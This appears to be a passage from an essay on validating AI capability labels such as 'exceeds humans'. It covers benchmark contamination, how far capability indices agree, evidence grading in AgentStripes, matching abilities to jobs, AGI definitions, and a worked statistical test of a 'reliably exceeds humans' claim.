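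The ImageNet results are more reassuring. The newest models lost less on the new pictures than older ones did, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning had caused the lower scores. The researchers therefore attributed the drop to small differences in how the pictures were collected. The same may not hold for language models, because their training data can include the test questions. Keeping the questions private helps against leaks, but a developer can still practise on similar ones, and outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the test.

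### How do you measure something better than the best human?

A test that compares systems with people gives little further information once a system beats all the people. In chess, engines can play each other, so their ratings can keep rising, but the meaning of those ratings becomes less clear. Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the best engines would never lose to a human, however many games they played, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They win largely because they don't make clear mistakes. Against each other they draw so often that tournament organisers start games from unbalanced positions that the engines would not have reached on their own.

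Most work has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess. A computer can check a formal proof that no human could have found, but someone has to judge a business plan or a diagnosis. Expert judges may mark down a system's work if it is better for reasons they don't understand, or prefer it because it is polished. Checking a label above the level of the best humans therefore requires an objective result, such as whether the patient recovered, but such results often take a long time and depend on much besides the system.

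### Why isn't it enough that two indices agree?

Without a good criterion measure, people often compare indices with each other. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons both started rising faster in 2024. Lewis suggests that both accelerations may reflect a change in the benchmarks rather than in the models, so the two indices may not confirm each other.

Overlap alone can produce a good deal of agreement. Suppose two indices each average ten benchmarks and have six of them in common. Even if all the benchmarks were completely unrelated and varied equally, the two indices would have a correlation of

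$$\frac{6}{10} = 0.6$$

purely because they share data. Indices with no shared benchmarks can also correlate simply because newer models do better on nearly everything. A more demanding test is whether one index predicts which of two models released in the same month does better on the other.

Benchmarks can also agree because they use similar methods. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai and colleagues, looked at benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests. A shared scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared subject of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. When the researchers sorted scoring formats into only two groups, those graded by an AI model and all others, a shared subject no longer predicted more similar rankings.

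They also found that knowledge tests often agreed with reasoning tests as much as two reasoning tests agreed with each other, so agreement between two reasoning tests is weak evidence that either measures reasoning in particular. One test was probably misnamed. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests. A question might mention that Maria and John go to the gym together, ask which of them is strong, and offer "not answerable" as the correct option. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

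### What agreement and order are still worth

The agreement between the indices is still some evidence that they track general capability, because they could have disagreed. If one had ranked GPT-4 above GPT-5 and the other had done the reverse, at least one would have been a bad guide to general capability. The strong correlations between knowledge and reasoning tests also fit the idea that models differ in a broad ability that helps with both. That would weaken the case for a band called "expert reasoning" and strengthen the case for one that claims only general ability. But the study didn't separate general ability from specific ones, so it can't show whether such a broad ability exists.

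The evidence is better for rankings than for absolute scores. The models kept their order on the rebuilt ImageNet even though they all scored lower. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that ImageNet also predicted almost perfectly how 16 models would rank on other image-recognition tasks. They conclude that the benchmark is a sound guide to which model is better, but not to how often a model will be right elsewhere.

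A ranking of AI models can be sound while the place of humans in it depends on the choice of tests. A reliable ranking of models is therefore not enough to support the label "exceeds humans", even though the label is a claim about order. The evidence for stable rankings comes from comparing models with each other, and models tend to find the same things easy. People have different strengths from models. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people on Epoch AI's scale, average humans ranked above experts until the lab removed eight benchmarks.

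### Reporting the evidence separately

A label would be easier to judge if it came with a grade for the evidence behind it. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) does this for the engineering of AI agents. It rates 40 features of a released agent, such as whether the agent stops after a set number of steps, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). It separately grades the evidence for these ratings, from the developer's documentation up to independent testing. The ratings and evidence grades together determine the agent's level, from 0 to 7 "stripes".

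The calculation shows why the two should stay apart. Each feature earns

$$c = \frac{r}{3}\,e,$$

where $r$ is the rating and $e$ is a credit for the evidence, 0.5 for documentation and usually 0.7 for code. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation earns 0.5, and an adequate one that is visible in the code earns 0.47. The numbers are almost equal, but a buyer would want to know which of the two she was getting. For the higher levels, good documentation isn't enough. An agent can't get more than two stripes until test runs have demonstrated its most important safeguards.

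Naik and colleagues tried this on 30 public agents without running any of them, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 had no definite level because the AI judges hadn't seen the necessary files. Levels stayed the same in 27 of 30 cases when new judges rated the same evidence, but in only 11 of 22 when the evidence shown to the judges changed.

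The researchers call their scoring rules provisional. They chose the thresholds themselves, revised some rules after seeing results, and haven't compared the levels with how agents perform. Lowering one safety threshold by a point would change 13 of the 30 levels. They apply Kane's steps to their own scheme and report evidence for parts of the first two steps and none for the decision step. They advise against using the levels to approve an agent for use.

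AgentStripes rates how an agent is built rather than how capable it is, but capability bands could copy its form. One developer could publish "reliably exceeds humans (own benchmark, no outside test)" and another "reliably exceeds humans (independent comparison on real work)". Naik and colleagues also let a result lapse with each new release, and the same rule for bands would stop developers from passing an old label on to a new model. However, grading the evidence doesn't improve it, and readers may overlook the words in brackets as they overlook other definitions.

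### Matching abilities to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare AI systems with jobs on 18 basic abilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's thoughts. They measured six AI systems with a method based on ADeLe, and asked 410 employees in six fields how much each ability mattered for their work.

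This division of labour makes sense because employees know their own work much better than they know what an AI model can do. Jobs also change more slowly than models, so an employer can measure a new model and reuse the old job descriptions. Prunty and colleagues argue that predictable failures matter more than a high average. They compare this to the high jump, where it is more useful to know that an athlete can clear two metres than that she cleared 85% of her jumps.

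However, the employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the job requires. Suppose a job weights language at 50%, memory at 30% and spotting errors at 20%, and suitability is the weighted average of a system's scores on these abilities. A system that scores 5, 4 and 1 gets 3.9, while one that scores 3.5 on everything gets 3.5. If the job requires at least a 3 at spotting errors, only the second system can do it, despite its lower average. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using the scores to choose which systems to try out, much as an aptitude test helps to shortlist applicants who then have a probationary period.

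The results varied more across abilities than across model families, so choosing the right tasks may matter more to an employer than choosing the right supplier. But different kinds of work relied on much the same core abilities, so the importance ratings may not be much help in telling suitable tasks from unsuitable ones.

### Checking the definition first

Some disputes about labels can't be settled by evidence because the two sides mean different things by the same label. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes scoring a definition of AGI on five criteria and then establishing who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may change it.

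Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the framework on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Kind of definition | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | yes |
| Levels of performance and generality | no |
| Profile of human mental abilities | no |
| Speed of learning new skills | no |
| Ability to replace workers economically | undecided without evidence from the labour market |
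| Rejection of AGI as a yes-or-no category | no verdict |

More benchmark results would do little to settle such a disagreement. The same questions would make a band label easier to check. Critics could test a claim more specifically if the developer had to say which humans, tasks and working conditions "exceeds humans" refers to. Asking who gains from the label and who certifies it would also show when a developer certifies a label it gains from.

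The framework has had little testing. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, and says that others still need to apply the framework independently. The framework evaluates only definitions, so a label with an excellent definition could still be applied to a system that doesn't meet it.

### A prediction that can fail

The most direct remedy is to attach a prediction to the label. Suppose a developer announces that its system "reliably exceeds humans" at writing market reports, and predicts that experts will prefer the system's report to a professional's on 90% of new tasks. Before the test, the developer publishes the exact version of the system, the rule for choosing tasks, the professionals' qualifications and the result that would count as failure. An independent group then collects 40 tasks that arose after the announcement, so the system can't have seen them in training.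 For each task, experts compare the system's report with the professional's without knowing which is which.

The system wins 31 of the 40 comparisons, or 77.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so the label fails. If the system's true rate were 90%, the chance of 31 wins or fewer would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{31}\binom{40}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{40-k} \approx 1.5\%.$$

Even the lower end of the interval is above 50%, so the experts probably do prefer the system's reports to the professionals' more often than not. The developer could fairly claim that the system usually does better than these professionals at market reports, but not that it does so "reliably" as the developer defined the word.

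A pass would be less informative than this failure. With 40 tasks, the interval excludes 90% only if the system wins 32 or fewer, so a system with a true win rate of 80% would still pass about 44% of the time. It would take about 90 tasks to reduce that to roughly 20%. If the system won 36 of 40, the predicted 90%, the interval would run from 77% to 96%, which is compatible with the prediction but doesn't confirm it.

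Most of the expense of validating a band is people's time. On GDPval, tasks took an average of 404 minutes to do and results took 109 minutes to check. At those speeds, producing 40 human reports would take about 270 hours, and having three experts judge each comparison would take another 220. That is about 12 weeks of full-time work, or $49,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The organisers also have to find people who are qualified, available and independent of the developer. Once the tasks are public, other developers can train on them, so the next check needs new tasks.

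The check also leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know. A slightly awkward report and a disastrous one count as the same kind of loss, and 40 tasks are too few to detect a disaster that happens once in 500. The experts see only the finished reports, so the result doesn't reflect the system's cost or how well an ordinary employee would use it. They may also recognise the AI's style, which would make the comparison less blind.

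A firm that only wants to decide whether to use the system can run the same check on its own tasks and ignore the label. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the firm's results take the place of the inference from the benchmark.

To validate the band itself, evaluators would have to test several systems and see whether those with higher scores win more often. For the cut score of 80, they might choose systems that score 70, 78, 82 and 90. They can reuse the human reports, so testing four systems would take about 1,140 hours instead of 1,960. If the systems at 78 and 82 won equally often, it would be hard to defend giving them different labels. However, 40 tasks could reveal only a large difference between the two systems.
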